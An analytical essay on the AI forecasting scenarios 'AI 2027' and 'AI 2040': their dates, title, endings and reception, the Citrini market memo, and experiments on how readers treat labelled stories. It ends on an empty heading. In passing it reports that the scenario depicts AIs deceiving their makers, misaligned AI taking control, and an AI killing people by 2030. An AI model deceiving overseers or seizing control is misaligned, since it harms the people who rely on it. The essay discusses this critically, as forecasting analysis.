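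Ngo had advised the team to remove every date after the deal. The pace after that depends on alignment research and on what citizens vote for, both of which are hard to predict. He expected that with 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by that year. In reply, thezvi argues that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out. This doesn't fully answer Ngo's proposal, since he would have kept the dates up to the deal, which show governments how soon they need to act. The later dates are less important to the advice. Under Plan A, governments can continue the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so 2040 is a guess about when they will be ready rather than a deadline.

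But removing the dates would also have hidden how long the authors think alignment will take, and that estimate is the argument for a long slowdown. The early press coverage was less misleading than Ngo feared. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal to slow everything down and delay superintelligence to 2040, although its headline called the scenario a "warning".

The other two objections concern the forecast on which the advice is based. Ngo thinks the authors treat a race between the US and China as the default, when leaders in both countries may be more afraid of AI's effect on domestic politics. Describing the governments as adversaries could also encourage them to behave that way. According to thezvi, Larsen answers that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and that a plan has to acknowledge this. Kokotajlo now prefers domestic regulation, which brings him somewhat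 closer to Ngo's view, though he credits the change to feedback from a variety of people.

Ngo also expects the AI industry to gain power gradually over ten or twenty years, because AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores. Kokotajlo denied that his team had accepted a fast takeoff uncritically. He pointed to his forecasting record and to AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than his team predicted. This disagreement matters more to the recommendation than the one about format. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, says that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A, since it would impose heavy burdens to prevent something they don't expect soon.

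### What the team hopes for

Kokotajlo doesn't expect anyone to carry out the plan as written. Paraphrasing Eisenhower, he told 80,000 Hours that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He thinks that if humanity succeeds, it will be by improvising, but that its chances depend on how many possibilities people have thought through beforehand. He called *AI 2040* the beginning of a conversation and hoped that people would combine the best parts of several plans into something better. He also said he expects the outcome to be worse than Plan A.

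In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) asks others to write competing scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive. He argues that other proposals for handling an intelligence explosion are too abstract to judge because nobody has published a detailed story of how any of them would go. The authors need such scenarios to support their claim that Plan A is the "least bad plan" they know of. Their own text gives the alternatives only short scenarios, which one author, replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project announcement, described as less detailed and trailing off without a definite outcome. Negotiations also fail in the short versions of Plans B, C and D because the US refuses to let China verify US compliance, whereas in Plan A the US allows inspections. The authors had good reason to show how much verification matters, but a supporter of one of the other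 plans might have written its scenario with a more competent American government.

Nate Soares doubts Plan A would work as written, because he expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. He still calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

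## Choices in AI 2027 where the aims pulled apart

*AI 2040* openly combines advice with forecasting. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said that *AI 2027* recommended nothing, but accuracy was not their only aim. They also hoped that writing it would expose hidden assumptions, and that a wide audience would read it and take the danger seriously. Some choices they made while writing could help one of these aims and harm another.

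Aims that favour different options conflict only when the authors can't satisfy both with a simple remedy, such as a footnote or a published probability that makes up for what one aim loses.

### The year

The team finished a draft in December 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. AI Futures Project quotes his main reason in its history of these forecasts: an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that went into one version of the published timelines model. The story kept its 2027 date even though the team's own research had changed the lead author's forecast.

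Alexander said at the launch that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that changing it would be annoying. A co-author gave a fuller account in the comments on the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay about how uncertain such dates are. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than the team's average, because the co-author thought giving one person the final say worked better than "design by committee". The others found 2027 plausible enough. The co-author considers a modal year acceptable if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about using it. If four in five possible futures were slower than the story, as Alexander suggested, 2027 was near the 20th percentile, within that range.

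A commenter there had asked why the team hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, given that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The commenter feared that if 2027 passed without superintelligence, the public would dismiss the team as people from the tech industry who are always wrong. Someone else replied that a person who sees a serious risk coming much sooner than others expect should say so, even if it is less than 50% likely to come that soon. Both arguments are about how to warn people well. An earlier date makes a warning more urgent but shortens the time it stays useful.

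The co-author gave some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but wasn't sure this was decisive. How well the date would spread was not an explicit consideration. Looking back, the co-author thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views.

Urgency may have helped to keep the story in 2027, but the work of rewriting a nearly finished draft is enough to explain the decision. The front page mentioned from the start that the medians were somewhat later, but only in a footnote. The conflict over the year was small, because stating the medians more prominently would have restored most of the lost accuracy.

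A story that follows the most likely event at each step can also arrive at an early date, even if it isn't meant to persuade. One commenter compared the story to a project that should take six months, although its steps add up to only four. The longer estimate allows for delays, but no particular step is likely to have one. Suppose a story covers 24 months of progress, and each of those months has a 10% chance of a setback that adds three more. In any given month, the most likely outcome is no setback, so the story will take 24 months, while the average is about 31.

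### The title

The team decided separately to put the year in the title, where a footnote couldn't qualify it. After much discussion, they held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", because he saw the project as finishing his 2021 story. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then, the discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. He now thinks only the third would have been better than *AI 2027*, and he used it as an unofficial subtitle.

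He revealed this in a dispute in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post about the AI timelines of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Yudkowsky wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" so that the authors could pose as prophets, and that it made short-term gains at the expense of "more cooperative actors". This suggests that a failed date could also hurt other people who warn about AI.

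Yudkowsky had not objected to the title before publication because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed him for advice early on, probably before the scenario had a title, and would very likely have chosen a different title if he had complained. Yudkowsky noted that he might have made an error. Another member of the team repeated that 2027 was roughly the modal year, not a confident prediction, and that the team had said so on the website.

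The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the timelines in AI 2027 were too aggressive but told its authors not to worry much about the title. He argued that nobody would hold the date against them if, at the end of 2027, nobody still expected AI to remain a "normal technology", and that calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if people did. The team's forecasts in late 2026 make the first outcome look more likely than it did when he wrote. But Barak compared the title only with one containing a later year. A title with no year would have given critics less to use against the authors if people still expected AI to remain a normal technology.

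Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended stating the date prominently. He argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so in public, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and so that the prediction can be proved wrong if AGI doesn't arrive. A prominent date would serve both purposes if it stated what the team believed, but nobody on the team still had 2027 as a median when the story came out. One reader suggested the title "AI 2027-2047" and thought even this would understate the uncertainty, noting that Kokotajlo and Lifland each had more than 100 years between their 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence.

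Kokotajlo now favours the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but a commenter pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe this, so the title wouldn't have fit most of the story. The web address proposed for it in the survey also still included 2027. Another commenter doubted that any of the alternative titles would have attracted as much attention as "AI 2027", which is plausible, though nobody tested it.

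A short title with a near date is easy to remember and repeat, but it makes a modal year look like a deadline, and people repeat it without the explanation. Ord suggested a more accurate warning for policymakers, that the leading forecasters consider arrival in the 2020s possible and arrival by the end of the 2030s likely. That would work well in a briefing, but it is too long for a title.

### The two endings

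On AXRP, Filan asked Lifland why a forecast needed two endings when the team considered the race ending more likely. Lifland had to think back to remember the main reasons, which were to show what success would take, to avoid seeming overconfident and to appeal to a wider range of readers. The team also learned from writing the second ending.

Forecasters, like persuaders, have reason to worry about looking too confident, since a forecast should convey how unsure its authors are. Two endings without probabilities do this badly, because side by side they look about equally likely, although the authors thought otherwise. The authors also agreed that the people in the slowdown ending couldn't be very confident that it would go well, but the story shows only the version in which it does. If the committee had a 40% chance of voting to slow down, slowing down worked half the time, and racing always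 ended in disaster, the chance of a good outcome would be 20%, while the layout suggests 50%.

Two endings also make the forecast harder to grade. Whichever way a real committee voted, one ending would match, so the vote could not count against the forecast unless AI 2027 had given a probability for each result.

A line giving the odds would have solved both problems, even if it gave a range because the authors disagreed. AI 2027 could have included that line and still served as both a prediction and a warning, since the story would have stayed the same and readers could still have seen a way to avoid the catastrophe.

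### The prose

Alexander began volunteering part-time in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. In their author notes, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland said that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

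Alexander has said that the forecast isn't his. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert so that people will listen to the expert. The wiki page *AI Futures Project* quotes a later note in which he says, "I just rewrite some of their drafts." He decided to stop writing for the group's blog because promoting the scenario on a podcast had probably made him seem more central than he was.

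Splitting the work this way protects the forecast somewhat, because the person who made the story readable did not decide what would happen in it. The split would have helped little if the rewriting had made events more dramatic than the team expected, but Kokotajlo thinks the story went in the other direction. When a reader remarked that *AI 2027* seemed ordinary next to *What 2026 looks like*, he guessed that two-thirds of the difference came from how much the reader had learned about AI since 2021, and one-third from the newer story being more cautious, or "more… toned down".

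He blamed the extra scrutiny, the limited space and the number of authors, not Alexander's rewriting. The team had cut many subplots and ideas he liked. This is one author's impression rather than a comparison of drafts, but it is evidence against the suspicion that the team made the events more exciting to alarm people.

Engaging prose makes a prediction less informative, because a writer can't interrupt the story at every event to say how likely it is. The team put many of its numbers in a side panel and in the supplements, so the conflict is slight for readers who look there. Other readers can't tell from the even tone how much the team's confidence varied.

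### The number of surprises

Cutting subplots makes a story easier to follow, but it also tends to remove unlikely events. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* has too few such events, though he said adding more would have given critics "more ammo".

Reviewing drafts has a similar effect. If each of 100 reviewers independently has a 2% chance of finding an event too implausible, there is an 87% chance that at least one will object. Authors can ignore objections, but strange events need more defence than normal ones, and cutting them is usually easier. A thorough review can therefore improve each part of a story and still make the whole less typical of what the authors expect.

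Leaving major surprises out of the story also made its argument more persuasive. In a post about *AI 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had recommended the project for funding, describes it as a baseline that deliberately assumes nothing especially weird and only lets existing trends continue, though very strange things still happen. If the plot had needed a war or a financial crash to reach superintelligence, a sceptic could have rejected the conclusion by rejecting that event. Fewer surprises also make it easier to see what the AIs themselves cause, which serves the aim of illustration.

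If an accurate story means a typical one, a story meant to be accurate should have more surprises, while one meant to illustrate or warn should have fewer. Lifland's suggestion of sampling more crazy events would have made the story more typical, and the team could have added a note explaining that the events were chosen at random. But a note would not resolve the conflict, because critics could still quote the oddest event by itself and the plot would be no simpler.

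| Decision | What prediction favours | What illustration favours | What warning favours | What the team did | Real conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | The median, or a modal year clearly labelled as one | Any plausible year | An early year for urgency, or a later one to stay relevant | Kept 2027 and mentioned later medians in a footnote | No |
| Title | No year, or a range of years | A name that describes the contents | A short name with a near date | Called it *AI 2027* | Yes |
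| Endings | One ending, or several with odds | Several endings from the same starting point | A bad ending and a visible way to avoid it | Wrote two, without odds | No |
| Prose | Room for probabilities | Clear causes and effects | A vivid story | Had Alexander rewrite it, with numbers beside the text and in supplements | Slight |
| Surprises | About as many as the authors expect | Few, so that the effects of AI stand out | Few, so that critics have less to attack | Included few | Yes |

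### Where the aims help each other

In most of these decisions, the authors could have served all three aims reasonably well, partly because each benefits from concrete detail. They write on the front page of *AI 2027* that they tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. People can check a dated event against what happens. Fitting it to the events before and after it can expose a writer's bad assumption, and readers can picture it more easily than a general claim about risk.

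Kokotajlo also uses the finished story as a forecasting tool, moving his dates according to how fast events are following it. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the story's speed, which implied that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Three other methods gave similar dates by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AIs can complete, how much AIs speed up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for how fast events were following the story.

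The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for the other three methods. The team acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Still, he could not have made the comparison with a vaguer story.

A record of accurate predictions can also persuade people to read a warning. The blogger who wrote *On AI 2027* (2025) would normally have laughed at a forecast like this and ignored it, but read it only because Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had turned out so well. The blogger also noted that some of those predictions were slightly off in timing or detail, and that errors of this size could matter a great deal for a forecast of AGI in 2027.

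A good record is useful publicity, so people may be tempted to exaggerate it. Alexander writes in his launch post that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately takes this back and lists some mistakes. For example, Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen. Spicer had already graded the first three chapters and found just over half of the claims fully right. Alexander's correction was honest, but people are likely to remember "got it all right" instead.

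A team that hopes to issue more warnings has a good reason to be accurate, because fewer people would read the next one after a conspicuous failure. But a striking title attracts readers within weeks, while any loss of credibility comes years later and may fall partly on other people. The incentive can even make a story less accurate by discouraging surprises. Critics usually grade a story one event at a time, so an author who includes a realistic number of upheavals will probably get most of them wrong and look like a worse forecaster than one who leaves them out.

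## How readers take a story labelled a scenario

Critics who go through *AI 2027* one event at a time are judging it as a prediction, which is what its authors called it. Citrini Research asked readers not to treat its February 2026 memo that way, calling it "a scenario, not a prediction". US shares fell on the first trading day after the memo's publication, but the fall is weaker evidence than it seems that investors ignored the label.

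### A memo dated June 2028

Citrini, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, publishes research on investment themes. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the firm posted the memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* free on Substack, where it had more than 119,000 subscribers. The idea came from the co-author, Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. The post contains a fictional document, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which has two dates at the top, the real one and 30 June 2028.

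In the story, companies lay off office workers, spend the savings on AI, and use the better AI to lay off more. The dismissed workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers weaken and buy more AI to protect their profits. AI agents also shop around on people's behalf, which ruins businesses that depended on customers not doing so, such as delivery apps and card networks. Loans to software companies go bad, and the losses spread to life insurers that hold the loans. By June 2028, investors are asking whether $13 trillion of home mortgages are safe.

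| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 share index peaks near 8,000 |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The US is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, the most since April 2020 |
| September 2027 | Zendesk, a customer service software company, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan |
| November 2027 | The stock market crashes |
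| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and labour's share of GDP is 46%, down from 56% in 2024 |

The authors wrote much of the memo as news, with invented headlines in capitals about real companies, dated 2026 and 2027 and credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. At the end they tell readers that it is still February 2026, that the feedback loops haven't begun, and that they are certain some of the story won't happen. The memo also opens with a disclaimer, but people who saw only a headline or a screenshot may have seen neither.

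### The fall on Monday

The S&P 500 fell 1% to 6,837.75 on 23 February, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). The Dow Jones average fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%. Taipei Times (2026) reported that a fund that tracks software shares lost 4.8%, leaving it about 35% below its peak of the previous September. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

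The memo can be blamed only partly for Monday's fall, because investors had other news to react to. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. Trump announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) lists the tariff news alongside AI as a cause of the fall. There was also news from Anthropic about using AI to modernise old business software. IBM, which earns money from such software, fell 13%. heise's *Nervous stock markets* notes that IBM doesn't appear in the memo and that the Anthropic news may have been responsible.

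The timing doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) describes the S&P 500 opening roughly flat and rising briefly before fears about AI hit software shares and then financial ones. This seems to count against the tariff explanation, since traders had had all weekend to think about tariffs, but the same objection applies to the memo, which had been public since Sunday. The pattern best fits something that arrived or spread during the day, which could be a post going viral or the news from Anthropic.

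The pattern across companies is better evidence that the memo contributed to the sell-off. Losses were concentrated in the sectors it described, according to Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026), and Visa, Mastercard, American Express, KKR and Blackstone were among the companies that fell. A tariff on imports is unlikely to explain why card networks and private equity firms did worse than other companies. However, van Geelen and Shah had picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so any frightening news about AI would have hit much the same ones. Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks before the memo.

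Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how much a company's shares would usually move given the market's movement that day, subtract that from the actual movement, and treat the remainder, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. If a card company's shares usually fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%, but fall 5% on one such day, the abnormal return is −3.8%.

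Nobody appears to have published an event study of the memo. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closest, using 31 companies to test the effect of Anthropic's software news in the same days. Its sample shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the memo and the news. The control group, with which the other companies are compared, includes ServiceNow, a software company whose troubles are a turning point in the memo. If the memo lowered ServiceNow's share price, the control group fell for a reason unrelated to Anthropic, and the comparison would understate how much Anthropic's news hurt companies like IBM.

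Even if the memo caused the entire fall, investors need not have taken it for a prediction. In the story, the S&P 500 stands at about 4,960 in June 2028, 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If the memo persuaded an investor to raise the chance of this outcome from zero to just under 4%, and they otherwise expected the index to keep its value, the index would be worth about 1% less to them. Software shares fell further, by 4.8%, but the memo also has the shares of the most threatened companies falling by 40% to 60%. A rise of about ten percentage points in the chance of losing half their value would account for a 4.8% drop.

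The memo gave no probability for the scenario, but van Geelen put it at 10% to 15% in a podcast interview that week, according to a summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). On this rough calculation, prices moved no more than they would have if readers had shared his estimate. They would also have moved this way if a few readers had panicked and the rest had done nothing, and an index can't show which happened.

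### What became of the label

Some professional readers kept the scenario label. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026), a summary for traders published the same day, explained that the scenario was not the firm's base case, meaning the outcome it considers most likely. However, the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) stated without qualification that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028.

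Within two days, one journalist described the same post first as a scenario and then as a prediction. On 24 February, Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, wrote that Citrini had explicitly framed the post as a scenario but that the story "risked mutating into fact" as it spread between investors' phones. On 26 February, in the same magazine, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". He clearly knew about the label, but it is hard to keep writing "in the scenario" before every event, and "predicts" is the ordinary verb for a statement about 2027.

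Readers also took the memo to have different purposes. Somebody treated it as a forecast by opening a prediction market, where people could bet on whether its events would happen. Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, treated it as an illustration and answered with another. His memo has the same title, dates and layout, but in it unemployment is 3.1% in June 2028. He called the original internally consistent but objected to its assumptions about how economies respond when technology makes things cheaper. Kokotajlo's team had offered prizes for this kind of reply.

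Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded with a report by its strategist Frank Flight. He mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of jobs "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack, although Citrini hadn't claimed any certainty. As Lichtenberg recounts it, Flight objected that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later, and that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, whose price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Finally, he argued that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes. For demand to collapse as in the memo, wages would have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to spend almost none of their profits.

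The job advertisements are evidence against a forecast of imminent layoffs, but they are weak evidence against the memo. In the memo, advertisements for software jobs fall sharply only at the end of 2026, and a story about an unlikely future can start from a healthy present. The argument about incomes is more damaging because it concerns whether one step in the story leads to the next, and if it is right, the memo fails even as an illustration.

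The economist Paul Krugman also concentrated on this point in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepted that AI might wipe out some middlemen quickly, as streaming wiped out video rental shops, but argued that when something cheaper replaces an industry, other people have more money left to spend. The one exception he allowed was that losers who were deeply in debt might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence of this. Citrini's long passages about software loans, insurers and mortgages describe a chain of such debt. The disagreement is therefore about how much debt the losers would carry and who would bear the losses, and a different label for the memo would not change it.

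Other economists doubted that change would come so fast. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of finance experts a related question, whether a productivity boom from AI would substantially lower the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% of responses were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed, according to the center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Anil Kashyap, one of the economists, thought the memo described large organisations changing course far faster than they plausibly could.

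Krugman compared the market's reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. Announcers occasionally said it was a drama, but some listeners still panicked at what sounded like news of a Martian invasion. Krugman thought that listeners in 1938 were already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war, just as investors in 2026 were anxious about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. He didn't mention that the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938, so claims that an audience was gullible, whether listeners or investors, need checking.

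### What the authors said afterwards

Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he hadn't expected the reaction. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* quotes him as saying that if he had thought shares would move, "I wouldn't have made it free". He believed that the memo had given investors who were already worried about AI something to focus on. According to Oninvest's *Alchemist who earned 200*, he acknowledged that his firm's own model portfolio wasn't built for the crisis he had described, which is consistent with his view that the scenario will probably not happen.

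Shah described a different purpose, telling Bloomberg that the report was meant "to prevent anything like what's described in the article from coming ...". By that account it was a warning, although the preface had described its "sole intent" as modelling a neglected possibility. In a television interview on 24 February, Shah called for a tax on windfall gains from AI and said that companies could cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. He had also bet against companies that he expected AI to disrupt, and he owned shares in chip makers. He too said that the size of the reaction surprised him.

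Within a week, one author had attached a probability to the story and the other a policy. Readers who took the memo as a forecast or a warning weren't simply misreading it, since its authors were by then talking about it in both ways. A label in a preface can't determine how readers take a story when its authors go on explaining it in interviews.

### Readers of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors told readers that their story was a prediction, and many readers believed them but misunderstood what it predicted.

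The story had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, and Vice President Vance later said he had read it. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was mostly positive, including from people who thought the story was wrong but worth reading. He was less happy that people focused on the date more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. Many learned, as the team wanted, that AGI could arrive soon. Others fixated on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to discover that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

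On 22 November 2025, the team added a note about modal and median years to the main text of *AI 2027*. The note was a clear improvement on the original footnote, but it came seven months after the release, long after the first rush of readers. Newspapers still mixed up the two kinds of date that winter, because their journalists had either not seen the note or not understood why the difference mattered.

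Labels failed in a smaller way on the team's website for its forecasting model. The graphs used Lifland's estimates because he was the first author, and the text beside them said so, but journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo. At the time of the November clarification, their median dates for AGI were five years apart, so the mistake could change what a newspaper reported. Lifland concluded that the team should display Kokotajlo's figures, since people would assume the figures were his anyway.

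Even careful readers can treat a story's details as claims. Daniel Filan, who had prepared thoroughly for his AXRP interview with Lifland, summed up the ending that the authors considered more likely as one in which everyone ends up dead. Lifland later replied that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everybody at less than 50%, and that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thought an AI in control of the world would give up very little by keeping humans alive. Filan also asked why the AI in the story waits until 2030 to kill people when it has been superintelligent since the end of 2027. Lifland gave some reasons, such as the time needed to build robots and factories, but said the team hadn't thought very much about the exact timing.

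These questions were reasonable, because when authors say their goal is accuracy, extinction in 2030 looks like part of what they expect. A reader would need the probabilities to know that the authors were confident humans would lose control, but close to evenly divided about whether humans would survive it.

### Experiments on detail and labels

Experiments on other kinds of text suggest why such misreadings are common. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported testing 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

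An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion. Yet the typical estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events together and 0.14% for the suspension, so a detail that should have lowered the estimate more than tripled it. In a similar test, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown over a thousand people, and a 3.1% chance to such a flood following an earthquake in California.

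The detailed version may not have misled people. Each person saw only one version, so the results prove that at least one group's estimates were wrong, but not which group's. Analysts asked only about a suspension of relations may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, which was a serious worry at the time. If so, the longer version reminded the other group of a way that relations could break down, and that group's higher figure may have been the more sensible one. An illustration is also meant to bring a neglected route to mind, though readers, like authors, can then overrate that route.

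Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) that telling readers a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to their absorption in it or their beliefs afterwards. They ran four experiments with nearly 700 people in all. Readers who were more absorbed in a story, or "transported", held beliefs closer to it afterwards. In one story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall, and readers who were more absorbed in it were more inclined to think that psychiatric patients should have less freedom.

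Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. Even the third and largest experiment, with 274 people, would have missed a real effect of a quarter of a standard deviation almost half the time if it had divided them evenly between two labels. A later review by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined the results of dozens of experiments. It found that stories shifted beliefs toward the views they expressed, with a modest average correlation of 0.17, and it found no consistent sign that fiction was less persuasive than fact.

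Warning readers that a story may contain errors doesn't work much better. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio had students read short stories that contained false statements about the world, then take a general knowledge test. The students repeated some of the false statements as answers, and warning them that the stories might contain errors didn't reduce this. They repeated fewer, but still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error. This suggests that a disclaimer in the preface of a dated AI narrative does less than a reminder at each event, though such reminders would be hard to fit into a lively story.

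The label's effect may also fade over time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) gave 81 people a fictional story containing either true or false claims, and found that the false claims had more influence after two weeks than immediately after reading. One explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember its source.

Experiments on AI risk have used much shorter texts. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry. So even a headline can have some of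 the effect intended by a warning. But a headline has no plot or label, and the experiments didn't test whether people could tell a forecast from a scenario.

None of these experiments used a dated AI narrative, and nobody appears to have published one that did. Researchers could easily run one by giving three groups the same story, labelled as a prediction for the first, as a scenario for the second and not at all for the third, and asking everyone when they expect AGI. They would have to ask again a few weeks later to find out whether any effect of the label lasts.

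## The charge of advocacy presented as forecasting

Some critics believe that *AI 2027* is advocacy presented as a forecast. This charge combines three claims: that its authors want to influence policy, that this wish shaped their predictions, and that the charts, credentials and long appendices lead readers to mistake opinions for research findings.

Each of these claims can be true when the others are false. A doctor who campaigns against smoking can still report cancer rates accurately, and a forecaster with no interest in policy can still present guesses as mathematics. Critics often show that the authors have a motive and then treat the other claims as proved, but each needs its own evidence.

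| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Policy work, efforts to reach officials | Indifference to who reads the story |
| Content | Published dates more alarming than the authors' own estimates, plot choices that follow their fears rather than their reasoning | Revisions that weaken their case |
| Presentation | Guesses that look like the output of a model, readers who overestimate the rigour | Guesses clearly marked where readers will see them |

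### What the authors want

The claim about motive is true, and the authors don't hide it. According to AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo oversees both research and policy recommendations. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy organisation, and Dean was a fellow at a policy institute. Congressional staffers and journalists have taken part in the group's tabletop exercises.

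Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland shortly before the release, for an article that The Star republished as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo told Roose that this kind of forecasting was an "elegant, convenient way to communicate your view to other people". A year earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, a belief that would give him a strong reason to care about policy.

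Saffron Huang and her interviewer at Reboot complained of nearly the opposite, that they couldn't tell what the authors wanted. The interviewer asked what the authors would change about the world if they had ultimate power. An advocate normally tells readers what to support, and *AI 2027* doesn't. Both complaints could be fair if the authors meant the story to prepare readers for later advice. Kokotajlo came close to saying this when he replied to Huang that recommendations would make more sense once people knew where AI was heading. But he said it openly, and the advice followed in a separate publication.

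### Whether their views shaped the story

Huang noticed that the forces driving the plot are the ones AI safety researchers already worried about. The AIs improve themselves, deceive their makers and benefit from a race that nobody dares to leave. The authors may have written their fears into the forecast, or they may have gone into AI safety because they expected these things to happen, and the overlap doesn't show which. Better evidence of advocacy would be a plot point that depends on a fear the rest of the story doesn't justify.

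Huang suggested that several of the story's choices make events faster or more dangerous. Safety researchers run enormous numbers of AI copies to do safety research without enough checks, although these researchers are the people most afraid of misaligned AI. Companies adopt AI as soon as it is good enough, and the story ignores that managers must first decide to. International coordination matters little, and the authors write that the good ending depends partly on luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

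The plot explains why the researchers are careless, since China is only a few months behind and their bosses want to keep going. It does much less to explain why businesses adopt AI so quickly. Coordination is a mixed case. The United States and China reach a deal in both endings, but only after superintelligence exists, and in both at least one side's AI is misaligned. Someone with more faith in institutions might have written an earlier deal, as the same team did in *AI 2040*.

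Roose also raised the possibility that authors who want a dramatic story might miss boring outcomes, such as AI mostly behaving well and causing little trouble. Neither ending of *AI 2027* is like that, and AI progress doesn't stall in either, although Lifland thought at the time that AGI was about as likely to arrive after 2031 as before. The authors could reply that a story about superintelligence has to include superintelligence. But then the story describes what would happen if AI advanced very fast, and readers who take it as a forecast of the next few years also need to know how likely such fast progress is.

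The assumption that the AIs would be misaligned is the best evidence that prior views shaped the content. Lifland has said that this was probably just the team's view when they started. But holding a prior view is different from wanting to influence policy. Forecasters have to start with some beliefs, and the team would probably have made the same assumption in a private report.

#### A business plan for OpenAI

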